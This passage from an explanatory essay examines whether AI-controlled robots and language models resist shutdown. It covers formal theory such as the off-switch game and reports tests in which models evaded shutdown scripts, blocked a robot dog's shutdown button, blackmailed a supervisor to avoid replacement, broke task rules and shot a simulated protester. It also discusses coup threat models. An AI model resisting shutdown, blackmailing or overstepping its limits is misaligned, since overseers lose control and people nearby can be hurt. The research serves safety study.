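His third theorem concerns how much a machine will sacrifice to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose the machine would rather find 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, which takes only a little patience. It will then give up all 50 facts in the first period if that prevents a shutdown and lets it find 101 in the second. More patient machines will give up more. This is a problem for designers because patience also helps make a robot useful. A household robot, for example, has to spend time fetching a mop before it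 can clean the floor.

### The off-switch game

The patrol robot is certain that finishing its round is good. Assuming that a robot is uncertain about its goal leads to a more hopeful result. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

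Suppose a robot is about to throw away a stack of papers. The papers have a 0.8 probability of being rubbish and a 0.2 probability of being tax records. Throwing them away is worth +10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −20 if they are tax records, so acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for an owner who never makes a mistake, she will stop it only if the papers are tax records, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

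If the owner errs with probability *e*, she sometimes stops the robot from clearing rubbish and sometimes lets it destroy the records. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 as long as *e* is below one third. If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 6.8.

A robot that is certain the papers are rubbish reasons differently. Acting is worth 10, and waiting can never be worth more than that. If the owner errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 9. The same calculation shows how quickly growing confidence reduces the robot's tolerance for human error:

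| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Owner's error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | None |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right would therefore bypass an owner who is wrong one time in twenty, even if its confidence came from poor training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only with a person who never errs. They also use a more realistic model of error than a fixed rate, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. When the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of waiting is:

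Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the average of the robot's estimate, and σ² is its variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more readily the person allows an action as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's judgment, and the second is what it would lose if the interruptions came at random.

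A robot could accept its owner's decision to switch it off and still try to protect itself from power cuts, because a lightning strike that cuts the power is not evidence about whether the robot's plan is good. To accept the owner's decision, the robot must treat a press of the off button as such evidence, which is reasonable only if the person pressing it has some idea what is going on. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that if a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

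The model has limits that matter for real robots. A robot that is less certain than it should be is less useful, because it waits when it ought to act. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what is good only from the person. A household robot has cameras and could read the papers itself, so it might do best to disable its switch, read them, and then decide what to do.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a person who communicates preferences that the robot must interpret. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, and it may disable the switch even then. The robot with the papers, for example, is uncertain but will still bypass an owner who errs more than a third of the time.

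### What resistance would require

These results suggest four conditions for a machine to resist shutdown as a means to something else.

- It has a goal that outlasts the interruption, so that stopping now would leave something undone.
- It has some representation of shutdown, so that its predictions differ depending on whether someone turns it off.
- It has the means to affect shutdown, for example with hands, through software, or by misleading the person in charge.
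- It has no disposition to defer to people that outweighs what it would gain by carrying on.

Thornley's example of a harmless machine is MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. It pursues a goal very well, but it doesn't model the possibility that people could shut it down, and it has no way to stop them. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is safe for similar reasons, since its map of the floor doesn't include people who might switch it off.

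A home robot run by a vision-language-action model comes closer. It can physically reach a switch, and its model's training text probably included the idea of one. It is less clear that the robot has a goal that shutdown would block. A model that has learned to copy recorded movements may just compute the next movement, without planning beyond it. A planning model that keeps checking whether each step of a request is finished would be more likely to have such a goal.

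None of this applies to a machine that fails to stop because it is broken. A worn relay, a frozen program or a lost radio signal can keep a robot moving after someone has pressed the button. A drone that carries on to its target when it is jammed isn't resisting its operator either, because its designers built it to keep going.

Engineers could tell a broken robot from a resisting one by changing the circumstances. If a worn relay is keeping a robot running, the robot will stop once they replace the relay. If a patrol robot is shutting a door to keep a guard away, it may look for another way to do so once they remove the door. The patrol robot should also behave differently once its round is over, because it then has no reason to interfere, whereas a worn relay fails during the round or after it. A single incident may not be enough to distinguish the two, so it would be a mistake to assume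 that every robot that fails to stop has a motive.

### Could other goals outweigh staying on?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that real machines would have so little reason to defer. He argues that an agent may be unlikely to pursue something even if it would help achieve one of its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, Thorstad writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He develops the point in a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Staying on may serve one of a machine's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want, so predicting its behaviour requires specifying all its goals and their weights.

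Suppose the patrol robot gives a weight of 0.30 to not obstructing the guard, in addition to the value it places on finishing its round. Closing the door would then gain it 0.25 and lose it 0.30, so it would leave the door open even if closing it carried no other penalty.

Omohundro could accept this example, since he claimed only that drives operate unless something counteracts them. The disagreement is over whether training will counteract them broadly and strongly enough. Thornley gives the best reasons to doubt that it will. Trainers can penalise a robot for blocking the button until it stops, but they can't tell whether it has learned to leave people in control or only to avoid the methods they penalised. The robot might still build a decoy button, give the guard misleading reasons not to press the real one, or get another machine to block the way.

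The counterweight might also be too weak. If the patrol robot came across a task worth 2 instead of 1, the same interference would gain the robot 0.50, more than the 0.30 it would lose by obstructing the guard. A robot could therefore behave well throughout training and then meet a task valuable enough to change its behaviour.

Thorstad replies that modern AI systems apply general lessons to new situations. He is responding to another formal argument, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training puts no limit on how a machine behaves in situations it has never encountered. On that assumption, a machine that had learned not to steal garden snakes might still steal an unattended albino snake. He argues that, in practice, a model that has learned what theft is would be unlikely to steal either. He adds that a machine needs to be trained specifically to avoid tampering only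 if it is otherwise disposed to ignore people's requests.

Thorstad's reply convincingly criticizes theorems that treat every unfamiliar situation as a complete unknown. It doesn't fully answer Thornley, who claims only that nobody can be confident in the aversion to tampering. A robot may understand what tampering is and still give too little weight to avoiding it. Thorstad accepts that training should include ample experience of shutdown requests.

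Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, takes a position between Bostrom and the critics. He finds that even if a machine's basic desires were chosen at random, rational choice would bias it in certain ways, including towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. This claim is weaker than predicting that almost any intelligent machine will resist being switched off. It gives designers a reason to offset these biases, but it does not imply that modest measures must fail.

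### What changes when someone asks?

Thorstad's other objection concerns when the machine makes its choice. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to. The dog has a *conditional preference*, one that applies once somebody has asked. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes a machine that nobody has yet asked to stop, so it doesn't show how the machine would respond to a request.

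A request to stop could change the machine's choice in two ways. The machine might care whether it carries on undisturbed or after someone has told it to stop, which would violate Thornley's assumption that a machine doesn't care about tampering as such. Or it might treat the request as evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game.

In the example of the papers, the robot starts with a 0.2 probability that they are tax records. If an owner who errs 10% of the time tells it to stop, that evidence raises the probability to about 0.69, because she would say so in 90% of the cases where the papers are records and only 10% of the cases where they are rubbish. The expected value of clearing them is then about −10.8, so a robot that aims to do what is best for her has good reason to stop.

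But the request may not stop a robot that is too confident. If the robot began 99% sure that the papers were rubbish, the same request would raise its estimate of the chance that they were tax records to only about 8%. Clearing them would still seem to be worth 7.5, so the robot would carry on unless it also valued obeying the request for its own sake.

A conditional preference also leaves open how a robot behaves before anyone asks it to stop. A dog that always drops things when told may learn to eat them behind the sofa. Similarly, a robot that would obey any request to stop could still gain by keeping out of earshot or hiding what it was doing. Thorstad includes this danger in his statement of the problem, which requires that a machine not try to prevent shutdown requests. He could answer that a machine that cared about people's wishes wouldn't hide from them, but he and Thornley disagree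 about whether training can make a machine care enough.

### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad mainly objects to using these arguments to predict that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control from humanity. Thorstad argues that this prediction requires machines to pursue power or avoid shutdown to a degree that would be catastrophic if they succeeded, not just to pursue some power or sometimes avoid shutdown. Such a catastrophe would also hinder many goals, so a machine that pursued those goals would have a reason to avoid it.

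Some people try to close this gap by pointing out that machines may end up with goals their makers didn't intend. Thorstad agrees that this happens but says the size of the error matters. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would have an unintended goal but pose no threat to humanity. The known failures mostly involve simple systems. In one experiment, a program rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

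Russell imagined a far more dangerous case, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which rejected it and said the aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This shows that the model could recognise the flaw in the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do with real equipment and a strong incentive, because describing the right action is easier than consistently choosing it.

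The missing premises matter much more for predictions of extinction than for safety in a kitchen or warehouse. A robot that pushed away a hand reaching for its switch could injure someone without seeking power over humanity. Thorstad says that opponents of the argument for catastrophe are unlikely to dispute that some AI systems already resist shutdown in some situations. A robot that resisted shutdown even once while holding a pan of hot oil could burn someone.

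## Have machines resisted shutdown in tests?

At least one robot has interfered with its own shutdown in an experiment. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can keep control of AI, put a large language model in charge of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model received pictures from the dog's camera and sent back commands to move. According to Palisade's *Technical Report*, published in February 2026, when the model saw a person press a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation.

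The experiment gave the model most of what it would need to resist shutdown. The model had an unfinished patrol, could see the button and read its label, and had access to software that controlled the shutdown. The experiment tested whether it would still defer to the person.

Pressing the button stopped the robot only at its next action, which gave the model a turn to respond. A switch that cut power directly to the motors would have prevented the interference. The trials therefore show that a model may interfere with a shutdown if it has the chance, but not how a well-designed emergency stop would perform.

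Palisade also tried explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown. Interference became less common, but in simulation the model still sometimes interfered, despite both the instruction and the button press. To find out why, researchers need to vary the instructions over many more trials, which is much easier without a robot.

### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Palisade had already tested this in software. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through simple maths problems on an isolated computer, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the computer down. An obedient model would make the request anyway and leave the work unfinished, while a model counted as resisting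 if it got round the shutdown and answered further problems.

ScienceAlert reports that eight of the thirteen models interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when given no instruction about how to respond. Six did so when instructed to allow shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 never interfered in either case.

How often a model resisted is more informative than whether it did so at least once in 1,000 trials. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about shutdown. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. ScienceAlert nevertheless lists GPT-5 among the models that resisted despite the instruction. Both accounts could be right if GPT-5 resisted in fewer than one trial in 200, which rounds to 0%, or only when the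 instruction was worded differently.

Grok 4's results show how much depended on the wording:

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 92.6% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if that interferes with the current task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

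A *system prompt* is text in which a developer sets standing rules for a model, and models are supposed to give it more weight than a user's message. The last row is therefore the strangest, because Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. This matters for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put a shutdown rule there, so that owners didn't have to repeat it with every request.

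Nobody has explained why moving the instruction to the developer's text made the models less obedient. Their stated reasons are weak evidence. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), which describes earlier tests by the same researchers, found that models often gave the higher rank of the developer's instruction as the reason for ignoring the user's. If that had been the real reason, the move should have made them more obedient. Other explanations were plainly false. One cited developer instructions to override the shutdown, when the model's instructions were to allow it.

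All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations. Grok 4's rates therefore can't reliably predict how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would behave. The study is more useful for understanding causes, because it kept the task the same and changed a few words.

### Unclear instructions, or something more?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, think unclear instructions caused the model's behaviour. The user had told it to solve the maths problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the researchers tested this explanation by building a similar environment and running Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each wording of the instructions.

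Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. The model's next step had to be requesting another problem, which triggered the shutdown. Trying to save its answers first counted as a failure. By this measure, Gemini complied 7% of the time with no instruction and 84% of the time after a request to allow shutdown. When the researchers told it that this request outranked all others, and that it should comply by continuing to ask for problems, it complied every time. It still complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same two wordings also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

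Gemini's written reasoning fits their explanation. In the runs where it failed to comply after the request, its reasoning included the need to finish its main task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the discussion below the post, one of the two researchers compares this to an escape room where a player who has just found the key hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early. The player will probably assume that the voice is part of the puzzle. A bare room with a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" might also look like a puzzle to a model.

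Rajamanoharan and Nanda also removed the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down by asking for the shutdown after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is good evidence against the idea that the models resist shutdown just to stay on. It isn't evidence against the argument from instrumental convergence, because under that argument resistance should also end once the task is finished.

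Some readers of the post objected that a model interfering with a shutdown to finish its current task is exactly what worries them, whether or not it cares about surviving. One of the researchers answered that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model adopts a goal only because a user has set it, the user can add the condition that shutdown always takes precedence. A goal that the model carries from one task to the next would be far more dangerous, because such a condition might not hold. The critics doubt that people can list in advance every harmful method a model might find useful. This disagreement is about future systems, so experiments with maths problems can't settle it.

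Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour mainly to a drive to complete the task, not to a will to live, according to ScienceAlert. But they disagree that clear instructions are enough to fix it. When readers blamed ambiguous instructions for the first results, the team tried four progressively firmer wordings. One OpenAI model, codex-mini, still prevented shutdown in 47% of trials when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that stronger wording in a later round again lowered resistance but often did not eliminate it.

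Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's clearer wordings in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than their own, so the two teams' results don't conflict. Some wordings remove the behaviour in this test, but a person could easily choose one that sounds just as clear and doesn't. Most owners of a household robot would never be much more precise than "Stop even if you haven't finished." Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that instructions which leave room for surprises could cause real-world accidents, but they distinguish this from a model pursuing its own agenda.

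A small replication supports both sides. In December 2025 a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety, repeated Palisade's test on o4-mini, putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample, a difference that chance could explain. With wording based on DeepMind's, it didn't resist in any of another 100 runs. That is encouraging, but a model that resisted 3% of the time would still show no resistance in 100 runs about one time in twenty.

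### Is there a survival drive as well?

If models resist shutdown only to finish the task, a threat to their existence should not make them resist more. Palisade tested this in 2025 by warning models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model tested. The researchers found the result hard to interpret because the warning was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognised the scenario as fictional and might have been playing a role.

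A reader of their post suspected that the models were acting as if an unseen examiner were grading them, as happens in training, and rewrote the instructions as scoring rules that gave points for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted and codex-mini resisted once. When a line much like "you will never run again" was added, resistance occurred in at most two runs in 100. The reader had adjusted the wording using two of the models, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Even so, if the models had a drive to survive, it can't have been very strong, because changing the scoring rules was enough to overcome it.

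Another experiment is harder to explain as a model trying to finish its task. Thorstad describes a test in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

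Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* covers an article by Peter Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, who considers it an open question why some resistance persisted despite clear instructions. He also warns against inferring an instinct from behaviour that happens to keep a machine running. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger also keeps itself running, but this alarms nobody because its designers built it in. For the maths tests, a drive to complete the task is the simplest explanation that fits nearly all the results. The behaviour in the blackmail test could have other causes.

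### How far the evidence reaches

Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that the Palisade study supports the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe.

The study used maths problems, so a model that finished them against orders hurt nobody. A model might stop more readily if it were doing damage, but this needs testing, because the same confusion about priorities could arise in a task that does cause harm.

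Thorstad also points out that this was one study of one task. The robot dog experiment added a second task, but the same organisation ran both, so it isn't independent confirmation.

His third caution is that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, a model already thought to pose unusually high safety risks, and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair when the instructions are in the user's message, but less convincing when they are in the system prompt, where o4-mini resisted in nearly a quarter of Palisade's trials.

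Finally, he cites DeepMind's finding that clearer instructions removed the behaviour. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested their wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, not on Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs under Palisade's firmest wording.

A company that wants to use a language model to control a machine can take little reassurance from these cautions, because a stop button that failed 2% of the time would be unacceptable on a factory arm, whatever the cause.

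### Newer models at ordinary work

The maths test was so odd that models may have treated it as a game. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid this by giving ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven jobs that resemble routine computer work. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. Two involved shutdown controls. In one, the model had to save the progress of a training run before a cost-control system ended it. In the other, it had to finish some analyses before its virtual computer went out of service. In both, the official procedure allowed the model to ask for more time, and the shortcut was to interfere with the controls.

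The researchers prepared eight versions of every job. They varied whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether the official procedure worked, how much was at stake and whether the shortcut was useful. With ten models and three repeats of each version, they did 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

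The 5.1% covers all seven jobs, only two of which involved shutdown, so it is not a rate of shutdown resistance. In one of the other jobs, the shortcut was to take credits from another team's budget. The rules also permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases. Three jobs, including the one on the expiring computer, produced 73 of the cases, and the other four, including the second shutdown job, produced 13. A review of all 86 cases found three apparent false alarms by the scoring software, all in the job on the expiring computer.

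The differences between versions of the test are more informative than the overall rate. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, the models used it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the job and in only 1 if it didn't. This pattern fits the patrol robot example, in which interference depends on how much it helps with the task.

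A search of these models' replies and readable reasoning found clear suspicions that the work was a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs. The escape-room explanation is therefore less persuasive here than for the maths problems, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

A follow-up with the two Gemini models also suggests a remedy. On the three jobs with the most cases, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to record that they were stuck. The samples are tiny, but it makes sense that a model is less likely to break rules to finish a job if admitting failure is acceptable.

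*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested still newer models by having them deliver a package with a simulated armed robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs and then went on with the delivery. Three other models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone. Nobody tried to turn the robot off, so this was not a test of shutdown. But it does show that current models differ greatly in what they will do to a person who blocks their task, and a person trying to shut a robot down is in much the same position.

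In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that software agents had exceeded their authorised scope outside such tests in mid-2026. Rogers (2026), in *Show Me the Off Switch*, moves directly from this incident to asking what people could do about an AI that had stopped taking orders. But an agent that enters a computer without authorisation can still stop as soon as someone tells it to. To show that a system resists shutdown, someone has to try to stop it and observe what it does next.

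### Three trials out of ten

Palisade's robot dog faced a shutdown attempt in each of ten physical trials, and the model interfered in three. If the trials were independent and each had the same chance of interference, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 7% to 65%.

Although the range is wide, the interference was probably not a rare fluke in this set-up. If the true rate were 5%, three or more cases in ten trials would occur only about 1% of the time. The interference also happened on a real robot with a real camera, which counters the objection that language models do such things only in text.

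Ten trials are too few to show that the model behaves better on a physical robot than in simulation, although the 30% rate on the robot looks much lower than the 52% rate in simulation. If the true rate on the robot were also 52%, ten trials would still produce three or fewer cases about 14% of the time. The simulated rate is also uncertain, with an interval from about 42% to 62%.

Ten trials would also be too few to declare a robot safe. A robot that interfered with a quarter of attempts to stop it would still pass ten tests in a row about 6% of the time. Palisade would need roughly 320 trials to estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points. Those trials would still cover only one model in one robot dog, with one conspicuous button and an unimportant patrol. Separate trials would be needed for other situations, such as when an owner tells a robot with arms to stop while it is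 cooking a meal.

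## Could robots turn an AI failure into a catastrophe?

Even if Palisade's robot dog had blocked every attempt to switch it off, someone could still have tipped it over. One robot that won't stop can kill the people near it, but not cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or a permanent loss of control over a country. That would require many machines to fail together, people to lose the power to withhold their help, or a fight between machines to grow faster than anyone could halt it, none of which requires a robot to resist its own shutdown.

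The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concluded in February that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Robots matter to that judgment because they could supply abilities that software lacks, such as repairing a power line or occupying a building.

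### The same fault in every robot

A company that runs its whole fleet on one AI model can give every robot the same flaw in a single update. Suppose 10,000 household robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault each day. If the faults are independent, about one robot will fail per day, and ten or more will fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If a shared flaw makes the robots fail together, all 10,000 will fail at once, on average once every 27 years. The average number of faults is the same in both cases, but the fleet with the shared flaw would have a perfect safety record until the first failure.

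Ordinary computers already fail this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The company withdrew the update in just over an hour, but many of the computers that had already crashed needed repair by hand.

An intruder could exploit the same uniformity. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers an attacker who breaks into many military robots at once, disabling some and taking over others. If one AI developer's systems had designed most of the robots in a hurry, reusing the same software, a few vulnerabilities might be enough to compromise the majority. Such an attack seems implausible if every type of robot has different weaknesses, so Forethought wants armies to use AI from several independent developers.

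Using several suppliers makes each failure smaller but failures more frequent. If four suppliers with separate models each ran 2,500 of the household robots, some group would fail about every seven years instead of every 27, though it would contain only a quarter of the robots. A single supplier might be the better choice if the fault is a nuisance, such as robots that stop working, but more frequent failures are worth accepting to limit the size of one that could kill. A maker can also send each update to a hundred robots and wait a week before sending it to the rest. That would catch a fault that appears quickly, but not one triggered by the first cold day of winter, or an intruder who waits on purpose.

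The argument about common failure applies most directly to homes. If one in a hundred faulty robots injured someone before its owner could stop it, the fleet of 10,000 would cause 100 injuries in a day, which hospitals across a country could handle. A fleet of ten million would cause 100,000. No humanoid fleet is close to that size today, since makers shipped only about 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Robot vacuum cleaners are numerous enough, but too weak to do much damage. The danger becomes serious when millions of strong robots run the same model among people. In factories, fences keep most people away from the robot arms, so a common failure would more likely halt production.

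### Soldiers who can refuse

When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some military commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Anyone seizing power by force has traditionally needed soldiers, who may refuse, stall or warn the other side, but an army of obedient robots would remove that check.

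The plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Elites took power by force or the threat of it more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as other forces stayed out. It describes several ways someone could acquire a robot force capable of the same thing. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, leaving it unclear what they should do when an order is illegal. A developer could train them to be secretly loyal to somebody outside the chain of command. A small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could seize control of them or build its own force in secret.

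All of these depend on AI much more capable than today's. Forethought assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It also concedes that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult with the methods available in 2025. The open route seems more likely to merit concern first because it requires no secrecy. A government in a crisis could order robots that put the leader's commands first and defend this as ordinary military discipline. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House already asked the Pentagon to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. This is a sensible rule against rogue machines, but it offers no protection if the leader gives an illegal order.

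Forethought proposes that military AI refuse illegal orders, and that control be divided so that no single person commands enough robots to stage a coup. A robot can refuse an order and still let anyone in authority switch it off, so the first proposal conflicts less than it seems to with the aim of building robots that don't resist people. A plotter who switched off every robot that refused to storm a parliament could not use those robots in the coup. Deciding which orders are illegal is harder, because courts and generals may disagree in a constitutional crisis, and a robot that guessed wrong could paralyse a legitimate defence.

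Anthropic's Dario Amodei shares much of this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that autocrats are limited today because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, with a powerful AI controlling each one locally and an even more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. He worries most about China, but also about democracies, whose safeguards against using the army at home could fail if so few people were needed to operate it. He still wants democracies to have such tools, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his rule that they should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

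In March 2026 he described the danger as one person commanding ten million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). The number of drones is less far-fetched than the idea of one person commanding them. Ukraine launches up to 9,000 a day, The Independent (Uganda) reports, and at that rate it would use ten million in about three years. The main obstacle is finding the crews. CSIS estimates that a typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, so flying ten million at once with crews of that size would take 30 to 60 million people. If each person could direct a thousand drones, the army would still need 10,000 people, any of whom might refuse, but if each could direct a million, it would need only ten, and a leader could probably find ten loyal people. The number of armed machines per person is therefore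 a better warning sign than the total number of machines.

### Could an AI system manage without people?

A similar check would apply to an AI system that pursued its own goals. As long as it needed people to mine metal, run power stations and replace broken parts, they could stop working for it. Robots that did all this, and built more robots, would remove the check.

Researchers at Forethought use the term *industrial explosion* for the rapid growth that AI and robots might bring. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss an argument that the industrial base could come to double every week, and the possibility that an authoritarian country loses the race to build advanced AI but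 wins the industrial race.

How quickly robots could become numerous depends on their doubling time. The world has about 5 million factory robots. If that number doubled every week, it would reach 10 billion in 11 weeks. At the 9% growth of 2025, it would take about 88 years. Readers of Hadshar and Davidson's *The industrial explosion* dispute its estimates, and some think they are too low. One reader asks why the fastest reproduction in nature should limit machines when a cheetah's speed doesn't limit vehicles. That is fair as a point about what is physically possible, but it gives no reason to expect such speeds soon. A robot factory needs mines, chip plants and a power grid, whereas a bacterium gets its materials from the fluid around it.

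IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots around the clock since 2001. This hasn't led to explosive growth in the number of robots, because assembly is only one of many steps in making a robot, and the other steps still depend on many people.

Upkeep is another part of that chain. If a million robots each needed one hour of human attention a week, upkeep would take 25,000 full-time technicians, enough for a strike to matter. If each needed one minute, about 420 would do, so people would lose most of their leverage long before upkeep became fully automatic.

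Factory robots therefore matter more to this argument than household ones, even though they are bolted down and most follow fixed programs. They could also make weapons for a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government wants to break up a company with a huge number of automated factories, and the company's chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones to attack officials. The production line has no human workers who could refuse or raise the alarm.

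Sceptics doubt that intelligence would let an AI get this far. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a professor's commentary, argues that a superintelligent system told to make paperclips would still need planning permission, and that courts and protesters would get in its way. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that the vaguer predictions of doom are not. In the same story, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. He says the temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result.

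Planning refusals and blocked bulldozers are forms of human refusal, which robots could weaken. Robots would still face Xing's obstacle, the difficulty of the physical work. But even without robots, an AI could get around human refusal if people don't know what they are helping with. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick someone into building and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run.

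### Weapons that react to each other

Two armed machines can start a battle that neither side ordered. Suppose each side's drones respond to an attack with 1.2 times the force they detect, and each response takes two seconds. If a commander needs 30 seconds to understand the situation, there will have been 15 responses by then, and the force will be about 15 times its initial level. If the drones responded with 0.8 times the force instead, it would fall to less than 4% of its initial level in the same time. Neither side's software malfunctions in either case. Each side may have tested its own drones thoroughly, but it couldn't test them against the enemy's secret software.

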